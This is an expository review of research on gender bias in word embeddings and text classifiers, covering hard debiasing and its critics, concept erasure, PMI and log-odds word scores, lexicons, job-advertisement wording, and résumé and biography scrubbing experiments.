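Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that both methods mostly hide gender bias. They took the published embeddings, removed the words that each team had listed as gendered, and labelled the remaining words by which way they had originally leaned on the line from "she" to "he". They checked whether those labels could still be recovered after debiasing.

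In the first test, the researchers took the 500 words that had leaned most strongly male and the 500 that had leaned most strongly female. A clustering algorithm divided them into two groups by similarity, without access to the male and female labels, and the researchers compared the groups with the original leanings. Random guessing would match the original leanings for about 50% of the words.

In the second test, they measured each word's bias as the percentage of its nearest neighbours that had originally leaned male or female, then calculated how strongly this percentage correlated with the word's own original lean. In the third test, they repeated the calculation for a list of professions.

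The fourth experiment used 5,000 words with a strong gender lean, half toward male and half toward female. The researchers trained a classifier on 1,000 of these words and had it predict the original lean of the other 4,000 from their vectors.

| Test | Google News | After hard debiasing | Standard GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
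| Correlation with neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation with neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier predicts original lean | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

All the numbers fell only slightly. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

The last experiment repeated three Word Embedding Association Tests with first names such as "Amy" and "John" in place of words like "girl" and "brother", which the debiasing methods handle well. The tests measured whether the gender of the names was associated with family or career words, arts or mathematics words, and arts or science words. For hard debiasing the p-values (the probability of an association at least this strong if the words were split at random) were 0, 0.00016 and 0.0467. For GN-GloVe they were 0.000077,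 0.00031 and 0.0064. All six are below the usual threshold of 0.05, though 0.0467 is only just below it. Gonen and Goldberg don't report the strength of the associations or any values from before debiasing, so the experiment shows that the associations survived but not how much weaker they became.

This is also the experiment that depends most on its measuring tool. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved that the test can report an association for an unbiased word if the words it is compared with are not equally common in the text. They also showed that the test is easy to manipulate. "Door" came out as more male than "curtain" when they compared both with "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female when they used "woman" and "man".

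The classifier result matters more in practice. Gonen and Goldberg worry about a program that screens job applications and learns from past decisions to favour words that men tend to use. Such a program can favour men without using "he" or "she" if other words still indicate gender.

### What the 2019 criticism leaves standing

The 2016 paper had already described the problem. Bolukbasi and colleagues called it indirect bias: two neutral words, such as "receptionist" and "softball", can be close because both lean female. They proposed a measure of how much of the similarity between words w and v is due to gender:

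β(w, v) = (w · v − cos(w⊥, v⊥)) / (w · v)

where w⊥ is what remains of w after the program subtracts its gender component. By this measure gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "softball" and "receptionist", and for −1% of that between "softball" and "pitcher". After hard debiasing, "receptionist" and "waitress" dropped out of the five occupations closest to the softball end of a line from "football" to "softball". "Infielder" and "major leaguer" moved in, but "bookkeeper", one of the most female-leaning occupations in the original embedding, stayed.

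The authors called this a promising sign but admitted that they had no reliable way to check it more widely. Gonen and Goldberg reply in a footnote that the 2016 paper did not quantify the extent of indirect bias before and after debiasing, and offered no remedy. Their criticism seems fair. The measure is also limited because it counts only similarity along g. In the toy example, β for "nurse" and "receptionist" is about 0.003, so almost none of their similarity counts as gender bias, although they belong to the same female-leaning group.

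Hard debiasing was designed to make each neutral word equally far from both members of each gendered pair, and its formulas guarantee this. Gonen and Goldberg grant that it is "a perfect solution to the problem of removing the gender direction", but they object that this direction is only an indicator of bias and should not be used to define it.

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved something stronger in the method's favour. Algorithms such as GloVe in effect compress a large table of how often words occur together. Call a word unbiased with respect to "man" and "woman" if its entries for those two words in the table are equal. If the compression is exact, and under some further conditions, the difference between the entries is proportional to

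w · (man − woman)

which is 0 once the program has removed that direction from w. Cleaning the vectors afterwards is then equivalent to training on text with no such bias.

However, the proof covers only the pairs on the list. Removing the direction from "man" to "woman" isn't guaranteed to work for "policeman" and "policewoman", whose vectors may differ in another direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may be why Gonen and Goldberg could still sort words by gender. The 2016 procedure also doesn't quite meet the proof's conditions, because it rescales the vectors to length 1 first and removes one combined direction instead of all ten.

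It is also debatable how much of what survives is bias. The most male-leaning words in the first test included "rookie", "training camp" and "journeyman", which are common in sports reports and would probably group together even if gender played no part. The most female-leaning included "breastfeeding" and "mums", an explicitly gendered word that the list of exceptions had missed. A good embedding should keep words on the same subject together, so no method could reduce these scores to chance without damaging the embedding. But the worry about job applications remains, because a program can use sports vocabulary to guess gender whatever the reason for the grouping.

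Finding out whether the surviving groups do harm requires testing a system that uses the embedding. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, make this point about bias research in general, and found that a third of the papers they reviewed reported only measurements inside the model. The coreference results are the best evidence here, and they show a real but partial improvement. Hard debiasing removed about half of the gap between stereotyped and reversed sentences.

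*OSCaR (2020)* points out that projection also weakens legitimate associations, such as the one between "pregnant" and "mother", which a coreference system may need.

### Concept erasure

Researchers who continued this work generally stopped choosing the directions by hand. Their goal, called concept erasure, is to change vectors so that a classifier can no longer recover a property such as gender, while keeping as much of the other information as possible.

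In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar, Gonen, Goldberg and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to separate male-leaning, female-leaning and neutral words. They subtracted the directions that the classifier relied on, as in neutralising, then trained a new classifier on what was left and repeated the process 35 times. They call this iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

After INLP had removed ten learned directions, a linear classifier correctly identified the gender lean of 54.4% of words. When the researchers instead removed the directions of the ten word pairs from 2016, the classifier was right about 80.7% of the time. INLP's advantage therefore doesn't come only from removing more directions. Embeddings contain many cues to gender that nobody would think to put on a list.

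After all 35 rounds, accuracy was 49.3%, and the three associations with first names were no longer significant. The correlation between the professions' original lean and that of their neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734, and a small neural network still recovered gender 85.0% of the time. A neural network can draw curved boundaries, which can separate groups that no flat boundary could, for example if the female words formed a ring around the male ones.

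*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one well-chosen projection protects about as well against flat boundaries as 35 rounds of INLP, although INLP did better on the association tests. Curved boundaries were harder to protect against. Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) found in *TaCo* that two leading methods hid gender from simple classifiers but not from neural networks.

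Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, came much closer to removing gender information from word embeddings. Their method looks for a projection that gives the male, female and neutral words nearly the same distribution, so that even a curved boundary barely separates them. On GloVe vectors, a neural network's accuracy at telling the three groups apart fell from 100% to 36.3%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The correlation between the embedding's word similarities and human judgements fell from 0.70 to 0.64.

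This method still starts from a word list. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's data, each word is labelled by its position along the main direction of the differences between gendered pairs, much as in 2016. Ravfogel and colleagues likewise labelled words by their position between "he" and "she". The list still determines which words count as male or female, though it no longer determines which directions to remove. A word whose gender association does not show up along the direction used for labelling gets the wrong label, or the neutral one.

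### Biographies and language models

The newest work has largely moved from single words to whole texts. The standard test uses about 400,000 online biographies, each labelled with the person's occupation and gender. The program should hide the gender while keeping the occupation recoverable. Each gender label applies to the person described, so the method needs no list of gendered words. However, the labels cover only two genders.

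*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains two networks. An encoder turns a text's vector into a new one, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original from the new vector and the gender label. Training penalises rebuilding errors and any statistical dependence between the new vector and gender. Since the decoder receives gender separately, the encoder can discard gender and keep everything else.

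Using vectors from BERT, a 2018 language model, a classifier then guessed gender correctly about 56% of the time, roughly chance, and occupation about 74% of the time. At the same level of protection, the best earlier method had an occupation accuracy of only 56% to 61%. Using vectors from the newer LLaMA 3.2, the classifier guessed occupation correctly about 81% of the time, but it still guessed gender correctly 63% of the time.

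Simai and colleagues prove that their method would erase gender completely under ideal conditions. One condition is that the rest of the content is independent of gender. These biographies don't meet it because more than 90% of the nurses are women, so anything that reveals the occupation also reveals something about gender. Simai and colleagues say that erasure does not guarantee fairness and that incomplete erasure can give false reassurance.

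Language models compute a new vector for a word each time it occurs, so they have no fixed table of words to clean. Researchers have instead adapted the 2016 idea to the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. Some of this work still relies on short lists. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation? (2025)* feeds pairs such as "He is" and "She is" into a model, subtracts the resulting vectors, and takes the first principal component of the differences as the gender direction, citing Bolukbasi and colleagues. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models (2026)*, on search systems that compare vectors, uses male, female and neutral versions of the same documents, which differ in a gendered term, and takes the average differences between versions as its directions.

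Instead of a gender direction, You and colleagues look for individual neurons that are unusually active for masculine, feminine or neutral sentences. When the model rewrites a text to fit one category, they switch off the neurons for the other two. In the two models they tested, most of these neurons were in the first few layers. But they generated their larger set of sentences from published lists of gendered terms, and scored the rewritten texts with a lexicon.

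*Beyond Bias Scores (2026)* comes closest to doing without a word list. It averages the difference between a model's activations for stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers to the same questions, then removes the resulting direction by projection. The questions come from BBQ, a benchmark that covers 11 kinds of social bias, so the method depends on the stereotypes chosen for BBQ instead of a list of words.

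## Finding words that are gendered by use and not by definition

Many of the words that still group by gender after hard debiasing, such as "receptionist" and "rookie", have no gender in their definitions, so a researcher has to find such words by counting how often they occur in text about women and about men.

### The ratio and its logarithm

The comparison that Dinan and colleagues made for Wikipedia biographies can be written as a ratio:

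ratio = P(word given gender) / P(word)

P(word given gender) is the word's share of all the words written about people of that gender, and P(word) is its share of all the words in the collection. A ratio of 1 means the word is as common in text about that gender as in the whole collection.

Suppose that a collection of biographies has 800,000 words about men and 200,000 about women, and that "modelling" occurs 200 times in the men's biographies and 300 times in the women's. Then

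P(modelling) = 500 / 1,000,000 = 0.0005

P(modelling given men) = 200 / 800,000 = 0.00025, so the ratio is 0.5

P(modelling given women) = 300 / 200,000 = 0.0015, so the ratio is 3

The natural logarithm of the ratio is called pointwise mutual information (PMI), and it is 1.10 for women and −0.69 for men. A PMI of 0 means no association, and a word three times as common as expected is as far from 0 as a word one third as common as expected. Stańczak and Augenstein report that many studies have used PMI to compare how texts describe men and women.

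Dividing by the amount of text matters because most collections contain more text about men. One measure in their survey, which Qian proposed in 2019, skips this step. It takes the logarithm of the male count divided by the female count and ignores the sign. With the numbers above, "modelling" scores 0.41. A word that makes up 0.1% of both the men's and the women's biographies would occur 800 times in the men's and 200 times in the women's, and would score 1.39. The measure therefore combines the amount of text about each gender with the choice of words.

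The ratio has a quirk of its own. A word that occurs only in the women's biographies has a ratio of 1 / 0.2 = 5, but one that occurs only in the men's has a ratio of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, so the scores for the two genders are on different scales. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, avoid this by subtracting one PMI from the other, which gives

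ln(P(word given women) / P(word given men))

For "modelling" this is 1.10 + 0.69 = 1.79, the logarithm of 6, because the word is six times as common in the women's biographies as in the men's. Their version counts how often a word occurs within ten words of a term such as "she" or "sister", and how often near one such as "he" or "brother". It needs a short list of explicitly gendered words, but no biographies with gender labels.

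### Taming rare words

If "velodrome" occurs only twice in the collection, both times in women's biographies, its ratio is 5, higher than that of "modelling". But both uses may come from the same cyclist's biography. The simplest remedy is to ignore words that occur fewer than some minimum number of times. This is crude, since it throws out many words and treats all the others as equally well supported.

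*Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) developed a better method for a different pair of groups, Democrats and Republicans in the US Senate. It used speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000 to show the problems with simpler scores. Subtracting one party's raw word counts from the other's made "the" and "of" Republican words, because Republicans had spoken more. Subtracting proportions showed a real difference, with Republicans talking about babies and Democrats about women. But words such as "to" and "the" still dominated the lists, because the share of a very common word varies more by chance than the share of a rare one. Deleting common words beforehand doesn't solve this, because many standard lists of words to delete include "her", which surely matters in a debate about abortion.

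Their log-odds score starts by adding the same imaginary text to both sides. In the biographies example, this could be 10,000 words in which every word is as common as in the whole collection. Let y be a word's count in the biographies of one gender, n the total number of words in those biographies, and a the word's count in the imaginary text. Then

odds = (y + a) / (n + 10,000 − y − a)

δ = ln(odds for women) − ln(odds for men)

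z = δ / √(1/(y for women + a) + 1/(y for men + a))

The square root estimates how uncertain δ is and is large when the counts are small. The table gives the scores for three words, calculated from invented counts.

| Word | Count, men | Count, women | Ratio for women | PMI for women | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| modelling | 200 | 300 | 3.00 | 1.10 | 19.4 |
| velodrome | 0 | 2 | 5.00 | 1.61 | 0.8 |
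| and | 24,000 | 6,400 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 4.6 |

"Velodrome" has the highest ratio and the lowest z. *Distinguishing words*, a page in the manual of the text-analysis program topica, treats a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 as roughly significant, so "velodrome" would not qualify but the other two words would.

The word "and" is only slightly more common in the women's biographies, but it occurs so often that even a slight difference is unlikely to be chance. The z-score measures how sure we can be that a difference exists, not how large it is, so a word list needs a minimum for both. Chance also produces some false entries, since about 500 of every 10,000 words with no gender lean would pass the threshold of 1.96. The formula also treats every occurrence as independent evidence, which is wrong for real text. If one long biography of a female cyclist used "velodrome" 40 times and no other biography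 used it, the word's z-score would be 3.8.

### The Wikipedia word table

Dinan and colleagues ranked words by the plain ratio, and their only filter for rare words was a minimum of 500 occurrences. These are the top ten verbs, adjectives and adverbs for men and for women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs | finance, presiding, oversee, survives, disagreed, obliged, filling, reassigned, pledged, agreeing | steamed, actor, kisses, towed, guest, modelling, cooking, kissing, danced, studies |
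| Adjectives | akin, vain, descriptive, bench, sicilian, 24-hour, optimistic, weird, ordained, factual | feminist, lesbian, uneven, transgender, feminine, female, reproductive, sexy, blonde, pregnant |
| Adverbs | ethnically, intimately, soundly, upstairs, alongside, artistically, randomly, hotly, lesser, convincingly | romantically, aground, emotionally, sexually, happily, socially, anymore, really, positively, incredibly |

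Many of the words in the women's columns are about bodies, love and feelings, while the men's verbs are mostly about running things and making agreements. This is the paper's best evidence that a list of explicitly gendered words misses something, but the table doesn't give the words' ratios, so we can't tell how strong the associations are.

"Steamed", "towed" and "aground" look out of place among the women's words. They probably come from articles about ships, which writers often call "she". The researchers' program identified biographies by looking for names in page titles and labelled each page by counting "he", "she" and "they", so it could have labelled an article about a ship with a person's name as a woman's biography. The paper doesn't comment on these entries, so this explanation is an inference. "Uneven" may likewise come from the uneven bars, an event in women's gymnastics. "Actor"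 is listed as a verb, presumably because the program that identifies parts of speech mislabelled it.

Lists of this kind often contain odd entries. Monroe and colleagues mention published lists on which "motorway" came out as a Labour word and "meth" as the most Republican word. Such entries often come from a quirk of the collection, which a person reading the list can usually spot but a program using the list to score other texts cannot.

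The men's columns make less sense than the women's, with entries such as "akin", "randomly" and "24-hour". The way the ratio is calculated may explain this. The Wikipedia data that the researchers used to train classifiers had about 10 million examples labelled masculine, 1 million feminine and 1 million neutral. With this mix, a word's ratio can reach 12 for women but only 1.2 for men. Many words therefore have ratios just below 1.2 for men, and small chance differences decide which rank highest. Comparing men's biographies directly with women's, as Valentini and colleagues do, would have been a fairer way to rank the words.

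Even the sensible entries have different causes. "Pregnant" mostly reflects biology, and "ordained" reflects the rules of churches that accept only men as priests. "Modelling" could be on the list because a larger share of the women in Wikipedia than of the men are models, even if editors describe male and female models in the same way. "Sexy" seems more likely to reflect a difference in how editors describe women and men. The ratio does not separate these causes. Stańczak and Augenstein repeat a warning from earlier research that such counts can lead to overgeneralisation when a collection mixes many kinds of text. Comparing biographies within one occupation would help, but the counts would be much smaller.

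The table also includes "female" and "feminine", which are gendered by definition. Removing such words to leave only the statistically gendered ones requires a list of explicitly gendered words.

### Lexicons of gender association

Some older English lexicons give ratings of how feminine or masculine words seem, so Dinan and colleagues were wrong to claim in 2020 that all English lists contain only explicitly gendered words. Stańczak and Augenstein describe four of these lexicons. Williams and Best covered 300 adjectives in 1990, and Clark and Paivio covered 925 nouns in 2004. Sap and colleagues published a lexicon of 7,136 words from social media in 2014, and Ramakrishna and colleagues published ratings for 10,000 words, based on film scripts, in 2015. Psychologists had been collecting such ratings since at least 1968.

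The lexicon based on film scripts rates words from −1 (most masculine) to 1 (most feminine), and "bride" scores 0.84. Such a scale can include words like "nurse" or "football", which a list with only a male and a female column would have to leave out or treat like "sister" or "brother". But a score does not show whether a word is gendered by definition, as "bride" is, or by stereotype, so ratings cannot replace a list of explicitly gendered words when a program has to treat the two kinds differently.

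According to Stańczak and Augenstein, the main limits of these lexicons are that they cover only the words somebody included, that they assume a word means the same thing everywhere, and that human ratings are expensive to collect. A word's rating can also differ from its ratio, because the rating reflects what people think of the word and the ratio reflects how writers use it.

The 2020 claim is close to the truth for lists used to remove gender bias from word embeddings. In hard debiasing, "nurse" must stay off the list of exceptions because the method is meant to make that word neutral. The compilers of such lists deliberately left out statistically gendered words.

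### Coded words in job advertisements

Dinan and colleagues themselves cite another counterexample, *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality* (Gaucher, Friesen and Kay, 2011), to support the point that people describe women and men with different adjectives. That study is about lists of masculine and feminine words, most of which have no gender in their definitions. Gaucher's 2010 thesis on the same subject, *Institutional-level Contributors to Inequality*, counts words such as "challenge", "analyze" and "lead" as masculine, and "support", "understand" and "interpersonal" as feminine.

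These words are on the list because of gender stereotypes, not because of counts of who uses them or whom they describe. Gaucher first checked how employers use them in a random sample of job advertisements. Advertisements in fields where most workers are men contained more masculine than feminine wording.

Four experiments then tested how people respond to advertisements that contain more masculine than feminine words, or the reverse. When the wording was masculine, participants guessed that fewer women worked in the occupation, and women found the job less appealing. Men preferred the masculine version in two of the three experiments on appeal. Women who read the masculine version felt that they would fit in less well, which seems to be why the job appealed to them less. The wording did not work by making them doubt their skills.

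This experiment is better evidence than a word count alone, because the researchers changed the wording and kept the job the same. The Gender Action Portal, a database of research at Harvard, lists the participants in the published study as 257 undergraduate students in Canada. They rated advertisements but did not apply for jobs, so an employer cannot work out from the results how many more women would apply after a rewrite.

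The experiments also tested the words in groups, so they support the idea that masculine wording as a whole puts some women off, but not that "analyze" does so by itself. A program that counts coded words would mark an advertisement for a "technical support engineer" as slightly feminine because of "support", even though the word is part of the job title.

### Why a longer list does not solve the problem

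If explicitly gendered words are too few, a list can also include words that are statistically associated with one gender. This works for some purposes, such as describing one collection of texts, where a researcher can publish the highest-scoring words and let readers judge them. Problems arise when somebody applies the list to other texts or to individual people.

A word's statistical association with a gender describes a group and may not hold for an individual. "Presiding" is more common in men's biographies, so a word list would count it as masculine, and a female judge's biography would gain a masculine point each time the word appeared. The word "she" rarely causes this kind of error. A classifier can weigh many weak clues like "presiding" against each other, but a simple count gives every word the same weight.

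The list would also need a cut-off. In the example above, "modelling" has a ratio of 3 for women and "and" has 1.05. Real vocabularies have words at every value in between, so any cut-off between gendered and neutral words is arbitrary, and the length of the list depends on it.

### Frequent words look masculine

A word's frequency can change its gender score, and not only because counts of rare words are noisy. Valentini and colleagues scored words in embeddings using the Word Embedding Association Test's method, with eight female words, such as "she" and "daughter", and eight male words, such as "he" and "son". The most frequent words leaned male on average in embeddings from two widely used algorithms, GloVe and word2vec. In GloVe, rare words also leaned female.

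To test whether this was a fact about English, the researchers put all the words of the 2021 English Wikipedia, about 1.7 billion, in random order. They did this five times, trained new embeddings on each version and averaged the scores. Shuffling keeps every word as common as before but makes its neighbours random, so no word should be associated with gender.

With both algorithms, more common words still leaned more male on average, and the lean was large for words with more than about 10,000 occurrences. Only about 12,000 of the 222,000 words in the vocabulary are that common, but they make up most of what people read. A list of male-leaning words from such an embedding would therefore include many words that lean male only because they are common.

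Valentini and colleagues hypothesize that this happens because the seed words differ in frequency. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in that Wikipedia and "she" 3.5 million times, and the eight male words together are about three times as common as the eight female ones. Earlier studies had found that embeddings place frequent and rare words in different regions, so a common word may end up closer to "he" than to "she" simply because "he" is more common. The shuffling experiment leaves few other explanations, and the researchers expect the same problem with any word lists whose two sides differ in frequency.

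The PMI score did much better. It showed no clear trend with word frequency in the original or the shuffled text, only a slight male skew throughout and more noise for rare words. A researcher who wants to know which words occur near women and men in a text should therefore start with a count-based score such as PMI. But PMI only measures how often words occur near each other. If "seamstress" often occurs near "she" and a rare synonym never does, an embedding may still capture the similarity between the two words, but PMI will not.

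### Different texts and tools give different lists

The baseball pitcher's surname that scored as masculine in the New York Times articles would not belong on a general list. Scores for ordinary words also change with the measuring tool, even when the words and sentences stay the same.

Sabir and Sharma (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles*, looked for gender associations in verbs and in nouns for objects. They built sentences such as "The chef mentioned that the recipe was crafted by", which a language model completes with "him" or "her". Their score starts with the model's probability for each pronoun and adjusts it by the similarity, in a word embedding, between the pronoun and one chosen word of the sentence:

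score = P(pronoun)^(1 − similarity)

Because a probability is at most 1, a smaller exponent makes the score larger. If "recipe" is more similar to "her" than to "him", the score of "her" rises more. In the chef sentence, GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, gave "her" a share of 53%. Taking "recipe" into account raised this share to 62%, and taking "crafted" into account instead raised it to 56%.

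Sabir and Sharma conclude that object nouns lean female and action verbs lean male. The nouns leaned female with all five embeddings they tried, with a male share between 36% and 47%. The evidence for the verbs is weaker, because their male share was 55%, 53% and 51% with three embeddings but 48% and 46% with the other two. When the researchers replaced the occupation with "someone", the verbs' male share fell to between 29% and 44%, so the same verbs leaned female with every embedding. On WinoBias, an older set of test sentences, the verbs' male share was 81% to 93%, but GPT-2 XL already favoured the male pronoun in 77% of cases there without any adjustment.

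The replacement word mattered too. With GPT-J, a model from 2021, the male share was 41% when the sentence began with "someone" and 65% when it began with "person", though any list would class both words as neutral. Results still depended on the embedding in newer models. With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, from 2024, the male share for verbs was 51% with one embedding and 48% with another.

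The scores also change over time. Valentini and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Garg and others that measured how strongly texts from different periods associated occupations with women. The associations rose and fell with the percentage of women in those occupations. A list of statistically gendered occupations therefore partly reflects the labour market when it was compiled and can go out of date, unlike a list of words such as "sister" that are gendered by definition.

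### What the male abstraction study measures

In the largest recent study of gender beyond explicitly gendered words, Guilbeault and Desikan found that abstract terms tend to score as more masculine. To check whether words such as "waitress" were responsible, they removed explicitly gendered terms, nouns for people, names and function words such as "the". The average correlation between masculinity and concreteness barely changed, going from −0.085 to −0.092 for single words and from −0.252 to −0.269 for phrases.

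This supports the objection that explicitly gendered words are only some of the words that carry gender. Among verbs of communication, for instance, "justify", "condone" and "vindicate" are at the abstract, masculine end, while "crying", "singing" and "whisper" are at the concrete, feminine end. A list compiled by definition would include none of them. The study's results also partly agree with Sabir and Sharma, since verbs scored as more masculine than nouns for physical things.

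But the correlation is a tendency across tens of thousands of terms, and it poorly predicts the gender score of any one of them. A correlation of −0.092 means that concreteness accounts for less than 1% of the variation in gender scores among single words, and it accounts for about 7% among phrases. Picking abstract words would therefore not produce a useful list of masculine ones. The scores also come from positions in embeddings, not from counts of the words writers use to describe women and men, so a masculine score for "condone" does not mean that the word is more common in men's biographies.

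Since the scores come from embeddings, word frequency could have distorted them, so Guilbeault and Desikan controlled for it. The correlation for single words was almost unchanged, at −0.091. For phrases, it shrank from −0.252 to −0.146 after they controlled for how common the component words were, and to −0.106 with further controls such as length and part of speech. It was still negative in 11 of the 12 models, so frequency doesn't fully explain the pattern, but the controlled properties together accounted for about half of the original correlation for phrases.

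The method still depends on explicitly gendered words, which supply the seed pairs. Guilbeault and Desikan also had to identify the other explicitly gendered words before they could test what remained without them.

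## Deleting gendered words before a system reads a document

Scrubbing means deleting from a document the names, pronouns and titles that reveal someone's gender before a person or a program reads it. It is common in hiring. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes removing names, gender and nationality from résumés as routine in public-sector recruitment. Some orchestras similarly have candidates audition behind a curtain to hide their gender.

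Deleting gendered words matters because programs can learn prejudice from past decisions. In 2018 Reuters reported that a résumé-screening tool at Amazon was biased against women. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021) explains that the tool had learned from past hiring that men were more likely to get jobs. It had no direct information about gender, but it picked up on words such as "executed" and "captured", which men used more often and which would not be on a list of explicitly gendered words.

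### The "Bias in Bios" experiment

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of deleting gendered words in *Bias in Bios*. They searched a public archive of web pages for English biographies that begin with a sentence like "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". They found 397,340 biographies of people in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers, and took each person's gender from the pronouns. Researchers later used the same collection to test concept erasure.

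The researchers then built three programs that read everything after the first sentence and guessed the occupation. One recorded only which words occurred, one averaged the word vectors, and one was a neural network that read the words in order. They trained each program once on the full text and once on scrubbed text, from which they had deleted the person's first name and eleven other words: "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms".

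Their measure of bias is based on the true positive rate, the share of people in an occupation whom the program assigns to that occupation. For each occupation,

gap = true positive rate for women − true positive rate for men

When given the full text, the program that recorded which words occurred recognised 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male ones, a gap of 16.5 percentage points.

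Women tended to do worse than men in occupations with few women, and men did worse in occupations with few men. The table shows the correlation between this gap between women and men and the percentage of women in the occupation.

| Program | Full text | Scrubbed text |
|---|---|---|
| Which words occur | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Average of word vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Scrubbing made the gaps smaller, and the programs guessed occupations about as well as before. That is a real improvement at almost no cost. But some gaps remained very large, and the correlations show that they still followed the same pattern. (The correlations don't show how much the gaps shrank, because halving every gap would leave a correlation unchanged.)

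In another test of how much the programs had relied on the deleted words, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and swapped the other eleven words for their counterparts, so that "she" became "he". This changed the predicted occupation for 5.5% of biographies with the simplest program, 12.2% with the word vectors and 4.6% with the neural network. Some female rappers were recognised as rappers only after the swap. Before it, the simplest program had labelled 14.7% of these women as models.

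### Proxies

A proxy is a word or fact that reveals gender indirectly after the explicit signs are gone. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the scrubbed biographies for proxies by training programs to predict gender from them. They used biographies of 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each of 21 occupations, so occupation alone could not reveal gender. The simplest program was right 65.5% of the time and the neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

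The neural network gave the most weight to "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". All five are explicitly gendered and would be on most gendered word lists, so this part of the result is more a criticism of a twelve-item deletion rule than of word lists in general. However, the researchers also plotted every word's correlation with gender and concluded that deleting all the correlated words would not be feasible.

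The network that predicted occupations gave more weight to "women" when the text had no pronouns, which suggests that it was using the word as a substitute. It did so even for occupations with little or no gap between its results for women and men, so a program can use gender without producing a gap on this measure. The researchers suggest that gender may help it distinguish similar occupations with different proportions of women, such as physician and surgeon.

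They also found that a network trained on scrubbed text, when tested on biographies that still contained "she", gave that word more weight than a network trained on the full text did. The word vectors already encoded roughly what "she" means. An employer who scrubs the training data therefore has to scrub the applications too.

### How gaps compound

A gap matters more when a recruiter uses the program to find candidates. Let π be the share of women in an occupation. Among the people whom the program correctly recognises, the share of women is

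new π = π × TPR(women) / (π × TPR(women) + (1 − π) × TPR(men))

where TPR is the true positive rate. If women are a minority and have the lower rate, the new share is always smaller than the old one. In the test data, 14.6% of the surgeons were women, so with the rates above the new share is 0.146 × 0.545 / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71), or 11.6%.

If a second program with the same rates searched only among the surgeons the first had found, the share of women would fall to 9.2%, and after five rounds it would be 4.4%. De-Arteaga and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind with the neural network, letting the gap change with the share of women, and the imbalances grew over ten rounds. Real professions also gain newcomers whom no program has filtered, so the simulation shows the direction of the effect better than its speed.

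### The masking test on Wikipedia

Dinan and colleagues ran a similar deletion test as part of their case against word lists. They trained a classifier to label Wikipedia text as masculine, feminine or neutral, according to whom it was about. They trained it again after deleting the words on a gendered list from the text, and a third time after deleting names as well.

| Text | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral | Average |
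|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 88.65% | 88.22% | 68.58% | 81.82% |
| Without listed words | 86.94% | 74.62% | 74.33% | 78.63% |
| Without listed words and names | 82.10% | 82.52% | 55.21% | 73.28% |

The average gives each label equal weight, so guessing would score about 33%. After both deletions the classifier still scored 40 points above guessing, compared with 48 points above on the full text. Most of the information it needed was therefore outside the listed words and names, which supports the claim that lists miss a lot.

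The test doesn't show that the remaining clues are unfair. A biography that mentions the uneven bars is probably about a woman, and there is nothing wrong with mentioning them. The neutral label also covers pages about things like volcanoes, which a classifier can distinguish from biographies without using clues about gender.

The fall of 8.5 points also shows that the listed words and names carry information that the classifier could not fully recover from the rest of the text. It probably understates how much they carry, because a deletion test measures only information that is not repeated elsewhere. In "She was a leading soprano", both "she" and "soprano" point to a woman, so deleting "she" may not hurt the classifier's performance, even though the word is an excellent clue by itself.

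The figures for single labels are harder to interpret. Accuracy on feminine text fell by almost 14 points when the listed words were deleted, then rose by 8 when names were deleted too. Deleting names can't have added information about women. More likely, the three separately trained classifiers had different boundaries between the labels, so the averages are a better guide.

### Real résumés

Parasurama and Sedoc studied job applications rather than web biographies or Wikipedia pages. They used 709,000 résumés sent to eight American IT firms by applicants who had stated their gender. Men and women often have different work histories, so the researchers paired men's résumés with those of women who had the same type of degree and field of study, and similar skills and amounts of experience. This left 174,000 résumés from each gender.

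They used a score called AUROC to measure how well a classifier could guess gender. AUROC is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen woman's résumé as more likely to be a woman's than a randomly chosen man's résumé. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table gives the scores for the paired résumés. Each row includes the deletions in the rows above it.

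| Deleted from the résumés | Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word-based | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word-based | 0.78 |
| 29 gendered words | Word-based | 0.75 |
| Hobbies | Word-based | 0.75 |
| Nothing more | BigBird | 0.82 |
| The 1,000 most predictive features | BigBird | 0.78 |
| The 10,000 most predictive features | BigBird | 0.72 |
| The 40,000 most predictive features | BigBird | 0.54 |

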